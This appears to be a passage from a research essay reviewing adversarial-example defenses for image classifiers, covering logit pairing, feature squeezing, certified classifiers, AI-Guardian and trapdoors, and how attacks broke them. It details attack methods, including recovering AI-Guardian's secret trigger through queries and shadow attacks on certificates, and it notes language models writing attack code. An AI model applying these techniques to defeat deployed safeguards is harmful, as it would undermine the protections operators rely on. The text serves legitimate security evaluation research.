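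Strictly, the 0.6% is a result for the released model, and nobody outside the original team could test the 27.9% directly. This is a reasonable caution about one number but a weak defense of the method, because the released model was the one others could download and rely on, and ten steps would have been a poor test of any model. If the unreleased models did withstand 1,000 steps, the defenders could have settled the matter by publishing those models or the result.

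In December 2018, Cihang Xie, who had proposed random resizing, still compared a new defense with the disputed figure. The paper, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), describes the robustness claimed for logit pairing as "subject to controversy", yet presents 27.9% as the previous best under ten steps of PGD.

Their own method adds filters inside the network to remove noise from its intermediate results, and trains on adversarial examples made with 30 steps. They tested it with the same perturbation limit of 16 levels and random target labels. Accuracy was 55.7% after ten steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000, and it fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network with the same adversarial training but no filters kept 39.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps, so more steps don't defeat every network. Accuracy that levels off as the attack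 gets longer is better evidence of robustness than high accuracy at ten steps, though another kind of attack might lower it.

Kannan and colleagues made adversarial images on a network trained with logit pairing and transferred them to the ensemble adversarial training model, whose accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. This result holds whether or not logit pairing makes a network robust.

### Starting again from another point

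PGD can end at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the perturbation limit. Attackers therefore rerun it from new random points and keep any image that works. If each start independently has a 10% chance of success, ten starts will succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), as with repeated tries against a randomized classifier.

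Restarts are easier for the attacker than repeated tries, though, because a white-box attacker can run every start privately and submit only the image that worked. If the network has no randomness, that image will work every time.

Across many images, the results of different starts are not independent, because all the starts on one image share the same loss surface. If a single start fools the network on 10% of images, ten starts may fool it on about 65% if their results are independent, or still only 10% if the same images are vulnerable from every start.

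Mosbach and colleagues' measurements fall between these extremes. They tested logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that penalizes large logits and needs less computation, on 1,000 MNIST images. Accuracy was 70.6% with the standard 40 steps and one start. Using 200 larger steps cut it to 39.0%, and 10,000 starts cut it to 5.0%. If each start had an equal chance of fooling the network on every image, ten starts would have cut accuracy from 39.0% to less than 0.01% (0.39¹⁰). Some images therefore had adversarial examples that very few starts could reach.

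They also plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts on individual images, for a network trained with another low-compute variant. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true label. A loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, therefore means that the true label had a probability below 10% and, since there were ten labels, that another label had a higher one. On some images, only a well-chosen start reached a loss this high.

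For logit pairing itself, they ran targeted attacks on a reduced version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet, again with a budget of 16 levels. The longer attacks also took larger steps. "Mixed" training used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images:

| Training | Clean images | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
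| Released model with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Mixed | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Mixed, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looked best after ten attack steps but was far behind all four adversarially trained networks after the strongest attack. The weak ten-step test had overstated the model's accuracy and ranked the defenses in the wrong order.

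Logit pairing did better in the version that Kannan and colleagues had recommended, which added it to mixed training. It raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%, and on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 10.5%. These gains are much smaller than the one in the original paper, from 3.9% to 27.9%, and they vanish or nearly vanish when training uses only adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure the gains were real, since logit pairing might just have made the remaining adversarial examples harder to find.

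*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) found a similar split between datasets. Under AutoAttack, logit pairing kept 37.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 34.5% for adversarial training with PGD, but 0.0% on ImageNet. Adversarial training kept only 0.2% on ImageNet, so the failure there wasn't specific to logit pairing.

### Limits on the attacker's computation

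Mosbach and colleagues' strongest MNIST attack could use 2 million gradients per image (200 steps from each of 10,000 starts), compared with 40 for the standard attack. They say in the notes on their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, that such attacks require a lot of computation, and they invite others to find attacks that need less. A defender might reasonably question whether anyone would use that much computation to fool a digit classifier.

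Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as any limit below several thousand iterations. Judging both sides of the logit pairing dispute by that standard doesn't require deciding whether 2 million gradients is too many. Engstrom and colleagues used at most 1,000 steps, and 200 steps from a single start were enough to cut logit squeezing's accuracy by nearly half.

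The amount of computation used in training also makes a low limit on attack steps hard to justify. Xie and colleagues trained on about 1.28 million images for 110 passes, with 30 attack steps per image on each pass. That comes to about 4.2 billion attack gradients, enough to run their 2,000-step attack on 2.1 million images. An attacker who wants to fool the network once needs a tiny fraction of that computation.

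A limit on queries is easier to defend than a limit on attack steps. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image. A company can enforce such a limit on its own service, at least for each account, but it can't stop someone from computing gradients on their own machine. A query limit therefore suits a black-box claim, but it would not have helped logit pairing, which was claimed to be robust to white-box attacks.

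Cost can also deter attackers without making attacks impossible. If a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each image that gets past a filter, an attack that costs one cent per image isn't worth running. But the spammer may be able to send the same image thousands of times, and someone who needs only one forged document accepted might pay a hundred dollars. Anyone who claims that cost deters attackers has to specify which attackers they mean and what success is worth to them.

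The claim also has to hold for the most efficient attack that attackers have the computing power to run. The attack on dummy classes outdid AutoAttack in only three steps, which shows how much a better objective can reduce the computation needed. A defender who honestly restricts a claim to ten steps still has to look for the best ten-step attack, and to lower the estimate of the computation needed when someone finds a more efficient method.

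The best theoretical argument for limiting an attacker's computation comes from cryptography. An attacker could in principle forge a digital signature by trying every possible secret key. With 2¹²⁸ keys and a trillion guesses per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years, so nobody objects when a signature scheme assumes that attackers can't. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), by Garg and colleagues, proves that assumptions of this kind can help in robust learning too. Its construction modifies a natural learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether the same is possible for unmodified natural problems such as image classification.

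Garg and colleagues also prove the converse, that nontrivial robustness of this sort requires a computationally hard problem. That condition is hard for a defense like logit pairing to meet. Going from ten steps to 1,000 multiplies the attacker's computation by 100, which requires only a faster computer or a little more time. No one has given a reason to think that finding adversarial examples for such a network is hard in the cryptographic sense, and PGD found them for nearly every image when run on the released model.

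A limit on computation is therefore a legitimate part of a threat model if the defenders state it in advance and can explain why real attackers would face it. Kannan and colleagues stated no such limit and, to their credit, didn't try to add one afterward.

### When software does the attacker's work

Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computation when testing defenses for image classifiers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) does the same for language models. Testing without such limits is the right way to find out whether a defense works at all, but a company deciding whether to use the defense may still want to know how much computation a successful attack takes.

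Much of that work has required expertise. Engstrom and colleagues first weakened logit pairing by changing one number in the defenders' code, but most attacks on other defenses required someone who could work out why the standard attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), including Tramèr, measured how well language models can break adversarial-example defenses on their own. Some defenses in the benchmark are written like homework exercises, and others are taken from real research code. An agent they designed broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defenses but only 54% of the exercises, so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

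These scores date from March 2025 and don't measure newer models. Even a score of 21% doesn't quite contradict what Tramèr and colleagues wrote, because an agent that reads a defense and writes an attack for it is tailoring the attack, which no fixed procedure does. But the scores weaken the case for relying on a shortage of experts. A defense that is safe only because few people have the skill or time to attack it becomes less safe as agents improve, even if its robust accuracy stays the same.

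## The Madry MNIST model and certified classifiers: attacks outside the claimed perturbation limit

Engstrom and colleagues stayed within the defenders' perturbation limit when they attacked logit pairing, so nobody could object that their changes were too large. Other researchers have deliberately exceeded a defense's limit because they thought it measured the wrong thing.

### A limit of 0.3 on every pixel

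Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits altered with projected gradient descent (PGD) by up to 0.3 per pixel, an L∞ limit of 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and their strongest white-box attack within the same limit reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the L∞ norm because earlier researchers had treated it as a natural measure of similarity, and they left measures closer to human perception to future research.

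Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also invited attacks from other researchers in *mnist challenge*, which released the training code but kept the weights secret until October 2017. Contestants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and a script checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3. The best of these transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76%. Once the weights were public, white-box attacks lowered accuracy from an initial 89.62% to 88.00% by August 2021. That drop of less than two percentage points in nearly four years is a far better record than that of thermometer encoding or logit pairing.

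Accuracy falls sharply just beyond the limit. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured 14.84% accuracy at 0.4 for a network trained this way. Mądry and colleagues found a likely reason when they inspected their own network, whose first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below certain thresholds. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect, but raising it to 0.4 does.

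### Many small changes or a few large ones

Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 stays within the limit, even though the change has an L1 size of 235.2 (784 × 0.3) and an L2 size of 8.4 (0.3 × √784). A person would see it as a haze or pattern over the whole digit. Changing a single pixel by 0.6 exceeds the limit, although its L1 and L2 sizes are only 0.6 and a person would see it as a speck.

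Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, therefore dropped the L∞ limit. Their elastic-net attack starts from an image x₀ and looks for an image x that minimizes

c · f(x, t) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's loss, which falls until the target label t's score exceeds the others by κ. With β = 0, the attack is the same as their L2 attack. The L1 term discourages tiny changes across the whole image. With β = 0.01, the value that worked best, changing a pixel by 0.001 adds 0.00001 to the penalty through the L1 term but 0.000001 through the squared term. For a change of 0.8, the L1 term adds almost nothing to the squared penalty. The attack therefore tends to change a few pixels a lot and leave most alone.

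Sharma and Chen made adversarial images from 1,000 digits, using three undefended networks, and transferred them to the defended one. When any wrong label counted as a success, they got these results, with sizes averaged over the successful images:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
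| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

"Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples" argues that the contest's L∞ limit of 0.3 is unrealistic and that L∞ size alone is a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is. In the paper's sample images, PGD examples with an L∞ size of 0.8 are much noisier than elastic-net examples with the same average L∞ size. The paper adds that PGD leaves visible noise even at 0.3, where its examples transfer poorly to the Madry model.

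The comparison supports Sharma and Chen's point about L∞, but they have less evidence that their attack is hard to see. They judged visibility by looking at samples and did not test it on other viewers. The sample pictures use κ = 10, at which the attack fails on 60% of images. At κ = 30 it nearly always works, but the average L2 size of its changes is 4.19, and Mądry and colleagues had warned that L2 changes of about 4 can also confuse people.

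None of these results refutes the 89.3% figure, because the average L∞ sizes are well over twice the limit. Sharma and Chen stated that they had relaxed the contest's rule. Their elastic-net attack is stronger evidence against a secondary result, the "quite good accuracy" that Mądry and colleagues reported against L2 changes of up to 4.5, using PGD as the test. The attack fooled the network on 94.5% of images, with an average L2 size below 4.5. Some of the changes must have exceeded 4.5, but such a high success rate for a transfer attack suggests that PGD was a poor test of L2 robustness. The thresholds may explain this, since a pixel below them gives PGD no gradient to follow.

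The attack also shows that the defenders' abstract is too broad when it describes "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". In the body of the paper, the guarantee covers only adversaries who make changes from a stated set.

Sharma and Chen also tried training the network with larger limits. At 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to about 11% even on clean digits, the accuracy a network gets by giving every image the same label. They took 0.3 to be the largest limit at which this training works. If so, the limit partly reflects what the method could achieve, and nobody had derived it from tests of what people notice.

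### Feature squeezing and a limit added later

Xu and colleagues proposed a detector that simplifies an image and checks whether the network changes its answer. On MNIST, it makes one copy with only black and white pixels and another smoothed by median filtering. If the network's probabilities are p for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the copies, the image's score is

max( ‖p − p₁‖₁ , ‖p − p₂‖₁ )

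The score ranges from 0 to 2, and the detector rejects images that score above a threshold, including about 5% of clean images. Xu and colleagues reported that it caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. These are combined figures for eleven existing attacks that did not account for the squeezing. Xu and colleagues left robustness to adaptive attackers for further study, but claimed that squeezing "considerably complicates" the task of an attacker with full knowledge.

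He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote an adaptive attack that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. Xu and colleagues ran it against their final MNIST detector. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 44% and 24% in two targeted versions. Xu and colleagues objected that these rates did not usefully measure robustness because the attack could change any pixel by any amount, which often produced unrecognizable or suspicious images. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

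Xu and colleagues were right that an attack needs some limit, but clipping is a weak way to test whether an attack can succeed within one. The attack was set to minimize the L2 size of its changes, and the changes in its successful images had average L∞ sizes of 0.79 to 0.89. If Xu and colleagues clipped the finished images, as their description suggests, they cut off most of the largest changes without letting the attack compensate by changing other pixels, as PGD can.

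Their own detection tests also used perturbations larger than 0.3. The tests included JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which both change a few pixels by large amounts, and each detected image counted as a success for the defense. Taking credit for catching such images is inconsistent with excluding an adaptive attack for making the same kind of change.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker didn't even need to adapt to the detector. The original evaluation had used κ = 10 for Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10 for the iterative sign method. They raised these settings and got the following results when any wrong label counted:

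| Images | Attack | Success rate | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative sign method | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

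Sharma and Chen recommend testing defenses with the largest changes that still leave an image looking like the original. They admit that the iterative sign method clearly distorts MNIST digits at the strength it needs to fool the model, but say the images produced by the elastic-net attack show little distortion.

Xu and colleagues' answer to He's attack also applies to the MNIST results, since every average L∞ size is above 0.3. The same answer doesn't help much on CIFAR-10. The iterative sign method needed nearly nine times its original budget for complete success there, but Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded the detector on 32% of images without any increase in κ. Its average L∞ size was 0.033, or about 8 levels out of 256. Xu and colleagues had run only the targeted version of this attack, which the detector catches at κ = 10.

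In their own CIFAR-10 results, the detector missed 45% of the images on which the iterative sign method had fooled the network, and 79% of those from the single-step method. The 85% figure combines easy and hard attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works best, so the claim of reliable detection on CIFAR-10 fails even without larger perturbations. The 98% figure on MNIST holds only for the original attacks at their original settings.

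### What a certificate guarantees

Certified classifiers avoid one of these problems because a proof covers every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A certificate of radius r for an image guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance r. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" could have certificates of unlimited radius.

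Researchers get a lower bound on robust accuracy by running the classifier on labeled test images and counting those that it classifies correctly and certifies up to ε.

One way to produce certificates is randomized smoothing. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, where p is more than one half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that no other label can win within an L2 distance of

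r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. The classifier has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for images that receive both a wrong label and a certificate. Such an image has to lie outside the certified region around the original, so their Shadow Attack sets no norm limit on the change δ. It maximizes

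L(x + δ) − λ₁ · C(δ) − λ₂ · TV(δ) − λ₃ · D(δ)

L rewards progress toward a certified wrong label. For randomized smoothing, the attack does this by making the noisy copies agree on that label. The other terms keep the change hard to notice:

- C penalizes large average changes in each colour.
- TV, the total variation, keeps the change smooth.
- D penalizes different changes to red, green and blue, so that the attack mostly makes areas lighter or darker.

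A smooth change can have a large norm without being easy to notice. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Increasing each by 0.02, about 5 levels out of 256, changes the image by about 7.8 in L2 norm (0.02 × √150,528). The average certified radius for clean ImageNet images was at most 1.04 in the settings that Ghiasi and colleagues tested.

Where the smoothed classifier gave an answer for the original image, the less restricted version of the attack always found an adversarial image. The false labels came with these average radii:

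| Images | Noise σ | Radius for clean images | Radius for attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images have larger certified radii on average, but the radii are clearly smaller in the last two rows of their table. The researchers tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save computation, which may have weakened the attack.

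They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method by Huan Zhang and colleagues that certifies L∞ limits by calculating how far a change can spread from layer to layer. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its smaller networks gave 28% of clean images a correct label with a certificate, and 33% of attacked images a wrong label with one. (For 2/255, the text puts the second figure at roughly 15%, but the table implies 46%.)

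The certificates on these images are valid. In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13, and the attacked version had a different label and a certified radius of 0.24. The two certified regions can't overlap, because an image in both would have two labels. The attacked image must therefore be at least 0.37 away from the original, and neither certificate covers a change that large.

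Ghiasi and colleagues agree that the certificates remain correct. Their attack refutes the assumption that a certified label is probably right, or that a certified image has not been tampered with. Someone who receives an unknown image can't check either from the certificate, because they don't have the original to compare it with. But the paper's title overstates the result, since the attack doesn't lower certified accuracy at any radius or refute a theorem.

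*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point about certificates, and adds that an attacker can use them to find smaller changes. A certificate gives a distance within which an image's label cannot change, so the attacker can skip that region when searching. The resulting attack found the smallest change more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

### Changes within the limit that alter the digit

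A perturbation limit can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the limit that make people see a different digit while the network keeps its original answer. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples.

With a perturbation limit of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background beside it to 0.4, so the stroke barely stands out. The automated attack takes digits with other labels, rotates and shifts them slightly, and picks the one closest to the original. It then changes the original's pixels to match that digit as closely as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

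They showed the images to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label:

| L∞ limit | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method at 0.3 agreed with the human viewers on none of the successful automated images at that limit. An undefended network agreed on 33%. The automated attack changed what people saw in about 21 of 100 images, so by human judgment the defended network's robust accuracy is at most about 79%. (With only 100 images, that could be off by about 4 points.)

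This doesn't contradict the 89.3% figure, because Mądry and colleagues defined accuracy using each image's original label. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 counts as correct even if the attacker has turned the 3 into a 5. The definition assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label, which is false for a substantial minority of MNIST digits at a limit of 0.3.

The same problem affects certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had proved that one of their networks kept at least 87% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. On the automated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the introduction to Tramèr and colleagues' paper). On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the certified defense, though they accept that the proof is correct.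 It is a break if the 87% is meant to measure agreement with people, but the images don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the test set's original labels.

A network can reach such a score because the test set doesn't contain these altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and still works after changes of 0.4, though people don't read digits that way. Training against larger limits made networks more robust by the usual measure, but they agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

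### What a limit is good for

Sharma and Chen criticized the limit of 0.3 for excluding changes that people may barely notice, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that it permits changes that turn one digit into another. Moving the limit in either direction would make one of these problems worse.

Switching to an L1 limit wouldn't solve this, because a limit loose enough to cover most of Sharma and Chen's attacks would also let an attacker change the digit itself. Their attack fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time, with changes averaging 34 in L1 size. Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits by changing as few pixels as possible, and people saw a new digit in 55% of cases. Those successful changes touched about 26 pixels on average, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so their average L1 size was at most about 26.

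Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple replacement distance is likely to do better. If a distance always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, one per label. Designing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original classification problem.

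The case for a fixed limit is that people can test it. The 88.00% figure from the MNIST contest is informative because a script could check whether the 10,000 images followed the rules, and neither side could change the standard after seeing the result. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had stated no limit and picked one only after an attack had succeeded.

But a defense that holds within its stated limit is useful only if real attackers face a similar limit. A forger who wants a bank to misread a handwritten digit cares whether a clerk will notice the change, and the clerk won't measure whether a pixel moved by 0.3 or 0.4. A network whose accuracy falls from about 90% to 15% between those values gives the bank little protection, even though its designers' claim is accurate.

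A defender can reduce the problem by reporting accuracy over a range of perturbation limits and in several norms. Mądry and colleagues did this in part, and their plots show accuracy dropping sharply just past 0.3. Such plots are more informative than a single figure if the attack suits each norm, and the paper's L2 results show what can go wrong when it doesn't.

The alternative is to let people judge each image. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest in which attackers may submit any image and the defense has to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker wins if the classifier confidently labels an image "bird" when every human labeler calls it a bicycle. This rule addresses both criticisms of the norm limit, because it allows large changes and excludes images that have really become birds. But it requires several people to look at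 every disputed image, which is much slower than running a script.

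## AI-Guardian and the trapdoor defense: how much the attacker was allowed to see

AI-Guardian, a defense from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, relied on keeping one small part of the system secret from an attacker who could have the network's weights. The attack that broke AI-Guardian started without the secret and worked it out. The dispute afterward was about which outputs the attacker needed to see.

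### A backdoor planted by the defender

A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a network. The network behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer chosen in advance. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) planted one as a defense in *AI-Guardian*. They had found that when an image contains both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, the trigger usually decides the answer.

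Their defense has three secret parts. A mask M marks the pixels to cover (0 for covered, 1 for untouched), a pattern Z supplies the new values for those pixels, and a permutation P assigns each label a substitute. Covering an image x gives

t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z

The network f learns to give the true label y for x and the substitute label P(y) for t(x). The deployed system covers every image it receives, runs the network, and translates the answer back:

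g(x) = P⁻¹( f(t(x)) )

Suppose the substitute for "3" is "7". The network labels a plain picture of a 3 as "3" and the same picture with the trigger added as "7", which the system translates back to "3". An attacker who has only f might find a perturbation that makes f label the picture "5". When the system adds the trigger to the perturbed picture, the network should still label it "7", so the final label is still "3".

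Zhu and colleagues reported that this cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.9% and made predictions 0.36% slower. They acknowledged that the trigger must be kept secure and that the defense has no theoretical guarantee.

They also reported that existing backdoor-detection tools could not recover the trigger. One of these, Neural Cleanse, looks for labels that behave differently from the rest. Its inventors had acknowledged that it stops working when more than 36% of the labels have backdoors, and AI-Guardian plants one for every label. Neural Cleanse's failure was therefore weak evidence that the trigger was safe.

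### Recovering the secrets

According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023), the threat model gives the attacker the network f and its gradients but not the mask, pattern or permutation. The attacker can also send images to the defended system and see its logits. On MNIST, they may change each pixel by up to 0.25.

His attack recovers the three secrets one at a time:

1. **The mask.** Send an all-black image, then the same image with one pixel turned white. If the logits are exactly the same, the system must have covered that pixel. Testing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes 785 queries.
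2. **The permutation.** Training has taught f to answer "7" when a 3 carries the trigger, so a small pattern that turns 3s into 7s should be unusually easy to find. For every pair of labels, search for a single perturbation that works on many images, and stop after ten steps. The easiest target for each label is its substitute. This needs no queries to the defended system.
3. **The pattern.** Build a copy of the defense from f, the recovered mask and the recovered permutation. Adjust the copy's pattern by gradient descent until its logits match the real system's. This can reuse the answers from the first step.

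Carlini tested each step on 100 networks with different random secrets, and every test succeeded. With all three secrets, the attacker has a complete copy of the defense and can run ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) on it.

On the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, the attack produced its chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. Carlini summarizes this as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of images that got a wrong label other than the chosen one. Because those images were also misclassified, robust accuracy was 0%, and the usual summary slightly overstates the defense's robustness.

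The cost was also low, since 785 queries to AI-Guardian are enough to attack any number of images.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote all the attack code. Carlini came up with the ideas, including some that failed, and told it what to implement, so GPT-4's task was much easier than breaking a defense on its own. He says he would have been faster writing the code himself.

### Results that should have raised doubts

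Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked impossible. Zhu and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with an L∞ budget of 2.0. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this budget lets an attacker replace a picture of a 3 with a real picture of a 5. AI-Guardian labels clean images correctly, so it would label the new picture "5", and the attack would succeed.

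That replacement requires no knowledge of the trigger. The trigger's secrecy therefore can't explain the low success rate, and the attacks must have been working badly. On MNIST, one standard attack succeeded 20% of the time with a perturbation budget of 0.75 but less than 10% with a budget of 1.0, even though a larger budget should never make an attack less successful.

### An objection about the confidence vector

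Carlini reports that the designers acknowledged that their defense was broken, and he thanks them for releasing their code and commenting on drafts. In comments to the press, Shengzhi Zhang, one of the designers, agreed that the attack worked on their prototype. But he objected that the attack needs the confidence vector, the list of scores for every label, which a deployed system may not reveal.

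This objection seems weak because there is little sign that the designers limited their claim to systems that return only labels. Carlini writes that his attack works "under the threat model studied by the original paper", and he records no disagreement about this from the designers who read his drafts. The sentence he quotes from them about secrecy is about the trigger, which attackers would "need to hack the server to obtain". Their list of limitations also mentions protecting the trigger but not hiding the scores.

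Carlini writes only that the attacker "is granted" access to the logits, not whether the designers granted it explicitly or never ruled it out. If they never ruled it out, their claim still covered systems that reveal scores, and excluding those systems after the attack narrows the claim.

The objection also raises the question of whether hiding the scores would have saved the defense. It would stop the first step as published, since changing one pixel of an ordinary image rarely changes its label. But an attacker could choose the image more carefully, by blending a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5 and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. After about 20 queries, they would have two nearly identical images with different labels.

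They could then make the same change to one pixel in both images. If the system covers that pixel, neither label changes. If it doesn't, the change will usually push both images to the same side of the boundary, so their labels will match. At two queries per pixel, finding the mask would take about 1,600 queries.

The permutation step needs no outputs from the defended system. To find the pattern, the attacker could use f to search for values in the covered area that change every label to its substitute, which is the effect that training gave the real trigger. This is only a sketch of an attack, and the attacker could mistake a pixel with almost no influence on the network for a covered one.

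Better evidence comes from an appendix in which Carlini mentions an attack that sends no queries to the defended system. He says it "worked well, but not as well as the query attack", and that he left it out of the main paper for clarity. He gives no success rate, but if an attacker can do well without seeing any outputs, hiding the scores is not enough to protect the system.

A company can legitimately return only labels and claim robustness for that setting. The 0% accuracy result wouldn't refute such a claim, because the attack used logits. But Zhang's objection isn't evidence for the claim either. Someone would have to test the defense against attackers who see only labels.

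### When a secret is protected

Keeping a value secret in a threat model limits what the attacker starts with, but doesn't stop them from calculating the value from what they are allowed to have. If the weights and permitted queries are enough to recover the trigger, an attacker who recovers it is still within the threat model, and robust accuracy has to account for that attacker.

If Carlini had instead broken into the server and copied the trigger, he could have made the same adversarial images, but his attack would have been outside the threat model. It would have shown only that the defense fails once the trigger leaks, which the designers had already said. His actual attack refutes their claim because he obtained the trigger by means the threat model permitted.

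Encryption keys meet a much higher standard, since an attacker can typically have a good cipher encrypt as many messages as they like and still not learn the key. Under the 2019 evaluation guidelines, a defense's secrets should meet a similar standard. Carlini points out that the AI-Guardian paper neither tried to extract the trigger through queries nor argued that doing so would be hard.

The trigger is also hard to replace. The network has to learn it, so changing it requires retraining, after which an attacker needs only another 785 queries. The paper advised users to try different patterns but did not define the set of possible triggers, so it is unclear how to choose a new one.

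The dummy-class defense had the same weakness, since anyone with the weights could work out its secret label pairs.

### Traps that attract an attack

Shan, Wenger and colleagues had also planted backdoors three years before AI-Guardian, in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), but they wanted attackers to find them. Their trapdoor defense, also known as the honeypot defense, gives each label a "trapdoor", a faint pattern that makes the network return that label. On CIFAR-10, each trapdoor consists of five small squares scattered over the image.

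An attacker who wants the network to classify an image as "dog" follows the gradient to find a small change that produces that label. The trapdoor for "dog" makes such a change easy to find, so the attack tends to produce an image that affects the network much as the trapdoor does. AI-Guardian adds its trigger to every input, but the trapdoor defense leaves inputs unchanged and only checks for images that resemble its trapdoors in this way.

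To do this, the defender records h(x), the network's activations just before the softmax, for many images that contain the trapdoor Δ. Their average is the trapdoor's signature:

S = average over images x of h(x + Δ)

The detector rejects an image when the cosine similarity between its activations and S exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way.

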